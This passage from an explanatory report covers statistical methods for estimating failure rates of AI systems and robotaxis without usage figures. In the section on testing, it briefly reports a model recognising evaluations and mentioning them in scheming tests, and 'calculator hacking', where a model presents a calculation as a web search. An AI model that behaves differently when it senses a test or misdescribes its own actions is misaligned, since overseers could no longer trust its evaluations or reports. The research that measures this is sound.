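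Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails, which could make the worst queries more dangerous than forecast.

### Hard prompts and recognisable tests

Many safety tests deliberately use prompts likely to cause trouble. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's record in ChatGPT with its results on one such test, made from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before.

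| Type of bad reply | Rate in the hard test | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies | Test rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |

No single conversion factor would turn these test results into rates of bad replies in use, because the two most common problems are in the opposite order. Bad replies about violence were 2.5 times as frequent as those about sexual content in the test, but only an eighth as frequent in use.

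A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. If it recognised 80% of test cases and behaved perfectly in all of them, a true failure rate of 10% would appear as 2%. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify records of the model's work as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. This shows that the tests are recognisable, but doesn't establish that the model behaved better because of it. In a set of tests for scheming, the model also referred to being evaluated in its own reasoning in 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

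### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues largely avoid both problems by testing a new model on old conversations. They take a random sample of recent chats, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then looks for bad replies. Situations appear in the sample about as often as in real use, so the share of bad replies estimates the failure rate directly, without separate estimates of how often each situation occurs and how likely the model is to fail in it. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

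OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares its forecasts with what happened after release. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations showed that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked.

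For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations predicted rates no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was more accurate than that assumption for eight. Replay is therefore most useful for warning of large changes. The same grader scored both the forecasts and the real conversations, so their agreement doesn't show that the grader is accurate.

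Agents are harder to replay because their actions can change files or send messages. The researchers had another model imitate the agent's tool responses for about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance.

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, published with users' consent. Williams and colleagues' estimates from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. In a related analysis, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Errors were roughly 37 times larger for the six types of failure most relevant to agents, such as misreporting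 completed work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little of the tool use in which those failures arise.

### Asking users

Outsiders can also survey users, who can report both the failures they saw and how much they used the system. Mengesha and colleagues suggest using survey data to estimate exposure to scams, and the same approach can produce a failure rate. In a hypothetical survey of 2,000 randomly chosen users of a coding agent, 60 say that it wrongly deleted a file in the past month. That is 3% of users, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 3.8%. If the 2,000 users averaged 40 sessions each that month and each of the 60 had one such deletion, the rate is 60 per 80,000 sessions, or 0.75 per 1,000.

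The survey can also help estimate the reporting probability, r. If three of the 60 had described the deletion publicly, r would be about 5% for public accounts, with a range of roughly 1% to 14%. Users can also mention errors they fixed without telling the agent, which would be missing from the study of coding-agent logs.

Survey answers need the same correction as an automated detector's results. Some people forget a failure, and others misremember the date or blame the agent for their own mistake. If 1% of unaffected users wrongly say yes, a failure that affects one user in 1,000 will appear to affect about 11 in 1,000. Surveys therefore work better for common failures than for rare ones.

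Who responds can also distort the result. People with a bad experience may be more likely to answer, while those who stopped using the product after a failure are missing from a survey of current users. An outsider without a customer list must first find the users. If one adult in ten uses the agent, reaching 2,000 users means questioning about 20,000 people. Even a survey with a perfect sample would miss failures that users never noticed, such as a subtle security flaw in code that appears to work.

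## Comparing risks without an exposure figure

An analyst with no usage figure, logs or survey can still compare some risks from the failures alone, by dividing one count of a system's failures by another count from the same system. Both counts come from the same amount of use, so exposure cancels:

(λ₁ × E × r₁) / (λ₂ × E × r₂) = (λ₁ × r₁) / (λ₂ × r₂)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for two kinds of failure. The result isn't a failure rate. It can fall because the first kind became rarer, because the second became more common, or because people's reporting habits changed.

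### Using other drivers' mistakes to measure exposure

When one driver causes a two-car crash, the other driver is there largely by chance. The more a group of people drives, the more often its members will be in crashes that someone else caused. A method called quasi-induced exposure uses the number of these crashes in place of miles driven.

Wang, Foss and Goodwin (2022), in *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina*, used this method to estimate how much teenagers drive before they get a licence, which nobody records. They looked at about 90,000 two-vehicle crashes in which the police thought only one driver had contributed and the other, blameless driver was 16 or 17. On average, 1.2% of the blameless 16-year-olds and 1.7% of the blameless 17-year-olds had never held a licence. If these drivers are a fair sample of drivers their age on the road, unlicensed teenagers did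 about those shares of the driving in each age group.

Researchers usually test that assumption by comparing the blameless drivers in two-vehicle crashes with those in three-vehicle crashes, whose involvement should be even more random. In North Carolina, the two groups were similar. For example, 48% of the blameless teenagers in each group were male.

The same counts can measure risk. *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* defines the relative crash involvement ratio as a group's share of at-fault drivers divided by its share of drivers not at fault. A group with 10% of the at-fault drivers and 5% of those not at fault has a ratio of 2.

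In rear-end crashes, an analyst can use the striking and struck vehicles instead of judging fault. Suppose human drivers hit the car in front h times per mile and drive E_H miles, so they hit h × E_H cars. Robotaxis drive E_R miles, a small fraction of E_H. If human drivers hit robotaxis in proportion to their share of traffic, they hit about

h × E_H × (E_R / E_H) = h × E_R

robotaxis. If the robotaxis hit the car in front s times per mile, then

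striking / struck = (s × E_R) / (h × E_R) = s / h

For example, suppose human drivers hit 1,000 cars from behind in a billion miles, or one per million miles. If robotaxis cover 10 million miles, human drivers will hit about 10 of them from behind. If the robotaxis rear-end two cars over the same distance, the ratio of cars they hit to robotaxis hit is 2 / 10 = 0.2. This matches their actual crash rate, which is a fifth of the human rate, but calculating the ratio doesn't require the mileage. The ratio also compares robotaxis with people driving on the same roads at the same times, which is hard to do with mileage data. But it covers only rear-end crashes, so robotaxis with a low ratio could still hit pedestrians.

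### Robotaxis in rear-end crashes

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang applied this method to 2,450 incidents that companies had reported under the SGO between 2021 and 2026. Only 828 of them happened by the end of 2024, when the data on human drivers stop. Those data come from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. Companies must report many automated-vehicle crashes that are too minor to reach the police, so Jang kept only the crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, a tow-away or an airbag deployment.

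In rear-end crashes of this severity, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind, a striking-to-struck ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The human ratio was 1.0 because a rear-end crash between two human-driven cars adds one to each count. If being hit is a fair measure of exposure, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often per mile as human drivers did.

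Other definitions of a reportable crash gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150. Without the largest operator, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, so the evidence about other companies is limited.

Older data give a similar figure. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) counted 252 crashes in which a human-driven car rear-ended an ADS-equipped vehicle and 67 in which the ADS-equipped vehicle rear-ended the human-driven car. The automated system was driving in 64% of the 252 (about 161) and 28% of the 67 (about 19), which gives a ratio of about 19 / 161 = 0.12. This support is only partly independent, because both studies use SGO reports.

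When people drove these same vehicles, the ratio was about 48 / 91 = 0.53, well below 1. These drivers may have been more careful than average because they were trained test drivers, or other cars may have hit them unusually often. In either case, the software may not account for the whole gap between 0.12 and 1.

### Abrupt braking

The ratio can mislead if robotaxis brake abruptly for no reason. In the earlier example, suppose such braking raised the number of rear-end collisions in which other vehicles hit robotaxis from 10 to 20. The method would treat the extra collisions as extra driving, so the ratio would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the robotaxis would look twice as good even though their driving had become worse.

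In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) found that the most common crash in the early tests was a conventional car hitting the test vehicle from behind. These crashes were about twice as frequent as rear-end crashes among conventional cars.

Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking would make the ratio too low, and looks for signs of it in how the vehicles were moving at impact. In several other kinds of crash, the automated vehicle was stationary far more often than a human-driven one in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, for instance, automated vehicles were stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes, the figures were 52% and 65%, so Jang concludes that the data don't show this bias there.

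That check is weak because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the car behind hits it. The automated vehicles were moving in 48% of the rear-end crashes and the human-driven ones in 35%, a difference that abrupt braking might explain.

The size of the result is a better defence. If driverless vehicles hit the car in front as often per mile as people do, other drivers would have to hit them from behind about eight times as often per mile as they hit human-driven cars (1 / 0.121 ≈ 8.3). Even at the upper end of the interval, it would have to be more than four times as often (1 / 0.23 ≈ 4.3). Abrupt braking could explain part of the difference, but it would have to be very common to explain all of it.

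### Which types of crash are over-represented

Jang also compared the share of crashes that each type made up for driverless vehicles and human drivers. Two differences held under every definition tried. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes.

| Type of crash | Driverless share divided by human share | Same, excluding crashes with a remote operator listed |
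|---|---|---|
| Turning across another vehicle's path | 0.23–0.46 | 0.09–0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 0.19–0.56 | 0.16–0.42 |

Each range covers six ways of making the two sets of crashes comparable. There are two columns because companies record driverless operation differently, as described earlier.

A smaller share doesn't mean a lower rate. The two are linked:

ratio of shares = ratio of rates for that type / ratio of rates for all crashes

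Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them while turning across traffic. Over the same distance, robotaxis have 200 crashes, also with 20 while turning across traffic. These turning crashes make up 10% of the robotaxis' crashes and 20% of the human drivers', so the ratio of shares is 0.5 even though both groups have turning crashes at the same rate. An engineer can use shares to see which types of crash make up an unusually large part of the total, but needs to compare crashes per mile to tell whether those types are unusually frequent.

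The mix also depends on where people use a system. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2024) found that 67% of crashes with Level 2 systems happened on highways, while 94% of crashes with automated driving systems happened in more urban settings. Drivers use Level 2 systems a great deal on highways, so the 67% figure doesn't show that these systems are especially bad at highway driving. Jang reduced this problem by limiting the human data to conditions in which automated vehicles operate and reweighting those data in one of the six comparisons.

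The finding on single-vehicle crashes is the more reliable of the two. Jang's language model also classified the type of each crash, but its answers matched the companies' structured entries only 74% of the time. It found every single-vehicle crash in the test data but also mislabeled some other crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting for its mistakes makes the driverless share even smaller.

The structured entries don't identify turns across another vehicle's path, so Jang couldn't measure the model's accuracy on them. The model would have had to miss more than half of these cases to account for the whole difference. Jang also calculated an upper limit without the model, by counting every crash between vehicles in which either was making a left turn or U-turn. The driverless share was still smaller than the human share in the unweighted comparisons (0.57 to 0.76 times as large under the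 wider definition of driverless), but larger in the reweighted one (1.24 times). The result on turning therefore depends partly on how the model classified the descriptions.

### Tow-aways, empty cars and company descriptions

Some apparent differences come from how robotaxi companies operate. In the full set of 2,450 incidents, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. Companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Counting every tow-away as a serious crash made reversing crashes look 10.3 times as prominent among driverless vehicles as among human drivers, and same-direction sideswipes 2.2 times. When Jang counted a tow only if it involved the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained and the ratio for sideswipes fell to 0.34.

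Empty cars distort injury comparisons. In 52% of driverless crashes, the robotaxi had nobody in it, so only people outside it could be hurt. Among the crashes that met the severity threshold, the share with any injury was as follows.

| Vehicles | Share of crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| Human-driven | 65.6% |
| Driverless, all | 28.1% |
| Driverless, occupied | 43.8% |
| Driverless, empty | 13.8% |

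The gap in severity between human-driven and driverless vehicles is 37.5 percentage points for all crashes and 21.8 for those in which the robotaxi was occupied. Empty robotaxis therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap. The smaller figure may still be misleading, because robotaxis may take different routes, or travel at different times and speeds, when they carry passengers.

Company-written descriptions can also obscure or omit facts. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model identified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang had told the model to consider only the geometry of the contact, yet its answers tended to follow the company's framing. This problem doesn't affect the 0.121 ratio, which Jang calculated from the recorded contact areas. Of the 112 crashes with a recorded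 airbag deployment, at least 20 had a description that didn't mention it.

### Two results on turning

Abdel-Aty and Ding appear to contradict Jang on turning. They report that accidents involving automated driving systems are 1.98 times as frequent as those involving human drivers during turns, and 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk. Their method helps explain what the turning figure means.

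In medicine, a case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't. Abdel-Aty and Ding used this design with 548 California crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS) as the cases and crashes of human-driven vehicles as the controls. They matched each case with five controls from the same place or a similar one nearby, on the same type of road, and also controlled for day of the week and time of day. They then compared what the vehicles had been doing before the crash.

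Because both groups had crashed, this result also compares the makeup of crashes. The odds of turning are the number of crashes in which the vehicle was turning divided by the number in which it wasn't. After adjusting for other features of the crash, those odds were 1.988 times as high for ADS-equipped vehicles (95% interval 1.42 to 2.78). This doesn't mean that an automated car is twice as likely as a human driver to crash when it turns. Abdel-Aty and Ding write in their methods that they were not comparing accidents with non-accidents, though their summary is easy to read as if they were.

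The two studies also define turning crashes differently. Abdel-Aty and Ding count a crash if the vehicle being studied was turning in any direction, while Jang's category includes crashes in which either vehicle turned across the other's path. If another driver hits an automated car from behind during the car's right turn, only Abdel-Aty and Ding would count the crash, and if another driver turns left in front of an automated car going straight, only Jang would. In this invented example, both findings are true of the same crashes.

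| What happened | Automated vehicles | Human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle turned across another's path | 2 | 5 |
| Another vehicle turned across its path | 2 | 5 |
| Vehicle was making some other turn | 18 | 6 |
| No turn | 78 | 84 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The automated vehicles were turning in 20 crashes and the human-driven ones in 11, so the odds ratio is (20 / 80) / (11 / 89) ≈ 2.0. But crashes with a turn across another vehicle's path make up 4% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 10% of the human drivers', a ratio of 0.4. Both results are close to the published ones.

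Jang also explains the difference by saying that Abdel-Aty and Ding included Level 2 vehicles. Their wider dataset did include them, but the figure of 1.988 comes from an analysis of ADS-equipped vehicles only. But a person was driving some of those vehicles, and the matched analysis appears to include their crashes, whereas Jang included only driverless operation.

### Reporting odds ratios

Drug regulators also lack a denominator, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. They look for drugs whose reports contain an unusually high share of one side effect, an approach called *disproportionality analysis*. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the main measures, including the reporting odds ratio, which is one of the most common.

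Suppose a database holds 100 reports about one chatbot, 20 of which involve self-harm, and 400 reports about other chatbots, 40 of which involve self-harm.

| | Self-harm | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | 20 | 80 |
| Other chatbots | 40 | 360 |

The reporting odds ratio is

(20 / 80) / (40 / 360) = 2.25

To allow for chance, Gupta, Bamimore and colleagues (2025), in *Finasteride Use*, give the usual formula for a 95% interval, in which a, b, c and d are the four counts:

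exp( ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

For the chatbot this gives 1.25 to 4.05. Analysts commonly treat a result as a signal worth investigating if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so this one would qualify. They would then read the individual reports to judge whether the chatbot contributed to the harm.

The ratio depends partly on how many other problems are reported, so it doesn't mean that the chatbot is 2.25 times as likely to lead to self-harm. If the chatbot had 180 reports of other problems instead of 80, the ratio would have been 1.0. A company could therefore raise its own ratio from 1.0 to 2.25 by fixing minor faults that had led to 100 reports, even if reports of self-harm stayed the same. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using such ratios to rank drugs by risk. Studies that compared the ratios with measured risks found only weak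 to moderate correlations. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, warn that misread results have caused unjustified alarm.

### How publicity can raise the ratio

Exposure cancels in the reporting odds ratio, but reporting probability cancels only if it differs between the chatbots by the same factor for every kind of problem. If people are twice as likely to report every kind of problem with one chatbot, its odds ratio for self-harm doesn't change, but if they are twice as likely to report self-harm and no more likely to report anything else, that ratio doubles.

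Suppose the chatbot in the example is no different from the others. It has 80 reports of other problems, so we would expect about nine self-harm reports (80 × 40 / 360 = 8.9). Then a widely covered lawsuit raises the reporting rate for this chatbot's self-harm cases from 4% to 9%. The nine reports become 20, and the ratio rises from 1.0 to 2.25 with no additional harm. Publicity about other chatbots can also hide a real problem. If their self-harm reports rose from 40 to 160, this chatbot's ratio would fall from 2.25 to 0.56.

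Finasteride, a drug for hair loss and enlarged prostates, shows how hard it is to separate publicity from a real effect. Gupta and colleagues calculated the reporting odds ratio for suicidal thoughts in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of side effects. In 2012, a patient foundation and media coverage drew attention to the drug's possible lasting effects on mood and sexual health.

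| Period | Reporting odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | 1.14 | 0.87–1.51 |
| 2013–2018 | 2.83 | 2.54–3.15 |
| 2019–2023 | 4.96 | 4.47–5.50 |

Dutasteride, a similar drug without the same publicity, produced no signal in any period. Gupta and colleagues suggest that greater awareness may explain the rise. But the European Medicines Agency's *Measures to minimise risk of suicidal thoughts with finasteride and dutasteride medicines* (2025) lists suicidal thoughts as a confirmed side effect of finasteride tablets and reports no direct link for dutasteride. Publicity may have brought real cases into the database as well as unrelated ones. So the ratio of 1.14 before 2012 was not good evidence that finasteride was safe, and the later ratio of 4.96 doesn't measure how dangerous it is.

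An analyst who can limit how much reporting differs can still draw a conclusion. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to do this for groups of people who use the same system. The analyst must know each group's share of users, but not the total number. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users and 17.5% of the people reporting harm, so they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If teenagers file at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as the average user, their risk is at least

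1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

times the average. Over-reporting by a factor of 1.75 would explain the whole difference.

We can apply the same division to the chatbot's ratio of 2.25. If publicity raised the relative reporting of self-harm by a factor of at most 1.5, a ratio of at least 1.5 remains unexplained. But dividing the lower limit of the interval, 1.25, by 1.5 gives 0.83, which is below 1, so chance and publicity together could account for the result.

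### AI medical devices and chatbots

The FDA also collects reports about medical devices, including those that use AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to AI devices. Reporters had classified 90.88% of them as malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths, compared with 77.05% for other devices. Babic and colleagues didn't calculate a reporting odds ratio, but their percentages give

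(90.88 / 9.12) / (77.05 / 22.95) ≈ 3.0

This doesn't mean AI devices malfunction three times as often. Their reports could contain a larger share of malfunctions because the devices cause fewer injuries, or because people don't recognise when a device has caused one.

The ratio also depends heavily on one product, a system for identifying microbes, which accounts for 319 of the 943 reports. All but three of those were malfunctions. Without this product, the ratio falls from 3.0 to about 1.9. Babic and colleagues suggest that such a product may be prominent because its maker is especially diligent about reporting. Some classifications are also wrong. Both reports listed as deaths stated that the death was unrelated to the device.

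Chatbot reports are even less suitable, partly because most people don't know where to submit them, as Reiter notes in *AI in Healthcare* (2026). A reporting odds ratio calculated from these reports could help an analyst choose which cases to read first, but a high value might only reflect which users had heard of the database.

### When every ratio improves and the failure rate rises

In this invented example, a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles in each of two years. In the second year, its cars start braking abruptly and also have more crashes of every other kind. In both years, 10% of crash reports from other companies concern single-vehicle crashes.

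| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi hits the car in front | 10 | 12 |
| Another car hits the robotaxi from behind | 40 | 80 |
| Turn across another vehicle's path | 10 | 12 |
| Single vehicle | 10 | 12 |
| Other crashes | 30 | 84 |
| **All crashes** | **100** | **200** |
| Striking-to-struck ratio | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Share involving a turn across another's path | 10% | 6% |
| Share involving a single vehicle | 10% | 6% |
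| Reporting odds ratio for single-vehicle crashes | 1.0 | 0.57 |

All four measures at the bottom of the table improve, even though every type of crash becomes more frequent and the overall crash rate doubles. They improve because the crash types they track increase by 20%, while other crashes increase much more.

An analyst without the mileage would see total crashes rise from 100 to 200 and could easily attribute the increase to more driving. Quasi-induced exposure would support that mistake. Other cars hit the robotaxis from behind twice as often in the second year, so the method would imply that the fleet had driven twice as far and that its overall crash rate had not changed.

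## Bayesian estimates when failures are few or absent

Even when a record contains no failures, an analyst with an exposure figure can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit is lower after a million crash-free miles than after a thousand.

### The rule of three

The Poisson model gives the chance of no failures at all in an amount of use E:

P(0) = e^(−λE)

The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

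e^(−λE) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / E = 2.996 / E ≈ 3 / E

Under the rule of three, if an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 per 1,000 tasks. Lowering that limit to 3 per million would require a million tasks without a failure.

Each observed failure raises the limit.

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / E |
| 1 | 4.74 / E |
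| 2 | 6.30 / E |
| 3 | 7.75 / E |

For example, Jang cites insurance data in which Waymo had two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles. The estimated rate is 0.08 claims per million miles, and the upper limit is 6.30 / 25.3 = 0.25, about three times as high.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on how plausible high and low rates were before the test, so it need not be 95%.

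### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / 0.38 = 7.9 notable incidents per million miles.

Now take a driver who has 4.06 crashes per million miles, a human benchmark discussed later. Over 380,000 miles, this driver would expect 1.54 crashes, and the chance of having none is

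e^(−1.54) = 0.21

About one in five such drivers would have the same clean record. Tesla would have needed about 740,000 clean miles (3 / 4.06) to bring the limit below 4.06.

The larger problem is that Tesla didn't define "notable". Motorhead counted three crashes a month from May to July in federal reports on Tesla's cars without a safety monitor, so at least six had happened before the claim. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four crash reports from that period. In one, the remotely driven car hit a tree stump in Houston. In two others, another vehicle was reversing. In the fourth, a car in Dallas turned into a parking entrance and hit a metal chain.

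If all six crashes count as failures, the estimate is 6 / 0.38 = 16 per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34. Someone could reasonably exclude a crash in which another vehicle reversed into the car, but a company that chooses its exclusion rules after seeing the crashes can nearly always reduce the count to zero.

Other crash counts don't cover the same driving as these miles. In *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, Dow (2026) contrasts the claim with at least 17 crashes in government records as of May. Most or all of those seem to have involved cars with a safety monitor, since Motorhead found no driverless crashes before May. Dividing 17 by 380,000 miles would give 45 crashes per million miles, but the crashes and the miles would come from different levels of autonomy.

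The 380,000 miles may also leave out driving without passengers. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, including the 380,000 without a monitor, but robotaxis also drive empty between trips. If a third of unsupervised miles were empty, the unsupervised total would be 570,000 and the limit would fall to 5.3 per million, provided the empty miles were also free of notable incidents.

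Motorhead later counted 24 driverless crashes through September in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million (95% interval roughly 8 to 18). These include very minor crashes, so the rate isn't comparable with a benchmark that excludes them. In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Dividing the 24 crashes by that total would make the rate look five times lower.

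### RAND's 275 million miles

Deaths are so much rarer than crashes that the rule of three requires enormous distances. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far automated cars must drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as people. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, give its starting point: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for US drivers in 2013. Setting the upper limit equal to that rate gives

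E = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles (4.74 instead of 2.996 in the numerator).

A car that is safer than a human driver can easily fail this test. If its death rate were half the human rate, it would have a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, its chance would be 74%.

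Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, cites an earlier calculation of the same kind that used 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 4.6. It gave 725,000 miles for crashes of all kinds and 300 million for fatal crashes. The second figure is close to RAND's despite the stricter standard because RAND counted deaths, which occur once per 92 million miles, while the earlier calculation counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes, or one per 65 million miles.

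A single company can now accumulate these distances, which once looked out of reach. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg. But the calculation assumes one unchanging system, and Waymo drove those miles with many versions of its software.

### Combining a prior with the data

A clean record shifts the odds towards a low failure rate, but the final odds also depend on the starting odds. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, Tesla would have had a 21% chance of completing its 380,000 miles without a crash. At a tenth of that rate, the chance would have been 86%. The clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 4. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one an 80% probability, while someone who started with odds of 10 to 1 against it would still have odds of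 2.5 to 1 against it.

A full Bayesian estimate considers every possible rate instead of just two. The analyst first chooses a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe before seeing the data. For failure counts, the most convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which two numbers define. These numbers work like an imaginary earlier test with a failures in b units of exposure. If the real test has k failures in E units of exposure, the posterior is another gamma distribution with a + k failures in b + E units, and the average rate is

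(a + k) / (b + E)

Suppose two analysts assess the same coding agent. The first has seen good results from an earlier version and chooses a prior equivalent to one failure in 10,000 tasks. The second thinks the new version is too different for those results to apply and chooses a prior equivalent to one failure in 200 tasks.

| Average failures per 1,000 tasks | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
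| Before the test | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| After 0 failures in 500 tasks | 0.095 | 1.4 |
| After 20 failures in 50,000 tasks | 0.35 | 0.42 |

After 500 tasks without a failure, the second analyst's estimate is still 15 times the first's. After 50,000 tasks and 20 failures, the two estimates differ by only a fifth, and both are near the observed rate of 0.4 failures per 1,000 tasks.

The posterior average is a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior average. The weight on the data is

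E / (b + E)

With 500 tasks, the test data have 5% of the weight in the first analyst's estimate (500 / 10,500) and 71% in the second's (500 / 700). The first analyst's low estimate after the small test therefore comes almost entirely from the prior. An analyst can show this by reporting the weight alongside the estimate, or by repeating the calculation with a prior that a sceptic would accept.

The limit depends on the prior even when the prior is meant to be neutral. With no failures, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the same 95% limit as the rule of three, 3 / E. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, is equivalent to adding half a failure and no exposure to the data, and gives 1.92 / E. For Tesla's 380,000 miles, the limit would be 5.1 failures per million miles instead of 7.9. We can't tell from the data which prior is better.

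### When exposure and reporting are uncertain

The estimates so far assume that the exposure is known exactly and every failure is recorded. If only a fraction r of failures is reported, having no reported failures over an exposure E gives an upper limit of 3 / (E × r) on the failure rate. For example, if an agent ran a million sessions with no reported failures, and between 5% and 50% of failures would have been reported, the limit is between 6 and 60 failures per million sessions.

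With N reports, the estimated failure rate is N / (E × r). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so if the errors are independent, their variances add:

variance of log λ ≈ 1/N + variance of log(E × r)

The first term is chance variation in the number of reports and shrinks as reports accumulate. The second doesn't depend on N, so more reports don't reduce it.

Suppose the analyst knows E × r to within an uncertainty factor of 3. The second term is then (ln 3 / 1.96)² = 0.314. With 100 reports, the uncertainty factor for λ is

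exp(1.96 × √(0.01 + 0.314)) ≈ 3.05

The following table repeats this for other numbers of reports, and for an analyst who knows E × r to within a factor of 1.5.

| Reports | Factor for λ if E × r is known within 3 | Factor for λ if E × r is known within 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

Collecting 9,900 more reports narrows the uncertainty factor only from 3.05 to 3.00. Ten reports with the better figure for E × r give a more precise failure rate than 10,000 reports with the worse one. When E × r is uncertain by a factor of 3, it becomes the main source of uncertainty after about three reports.

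An analyst can use the same formula to decide which missing figure to look for. Suppose there are 100 reports, exposure is known to within a factor of 1.5, and the reporting probability is known to within a factor of 2.8. λ is then uncertain by a factor of about 3.1. If the company published its exact usage, that factor would fall only to 2.9. If a survey instead narrowed the reporting probability to within a factor of 1.5, the uncertainty in λ would fall to a factor of 1.8. The analyst should therefore spend the money on the survey. For a system with mandatory reporting but secret usage figures, the analyst should look for the usage figures first.

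A simulation can handle small counts, for which the formula is less accurate:

1. Draw a value of E and a value of r from the ranges the analyst considers plausible.
2. Draw a failure rate from the gamma distribution with a + N failures in b + E × r units of exposure.
3. Repeat thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the failure rates.

This shortcut assumes that the number of reports doesn't change what the analyst believes about E and r. If the prior for λ is narrow, an unexpectedly low count might instead suggest that only a small share of failures was reported.

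### Conservative Bayesian inference

A gamma prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, but few analysts have evidence for that much detail. For example, they might be able to justify 90% confidence that a car meets its safety target without knowing how to spread the remaining 10% over the failure rates above the target. When there are few failures, the unjustified details can greatly affect the result.

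Zhao, Robu and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011 for other safety-critical software. The analyst states only the beliefs they can defend, and CBI uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

In the version for automated cars, the analyst wants to show that the rate of fatal events per mile is no higher than p, and states two beliefs:

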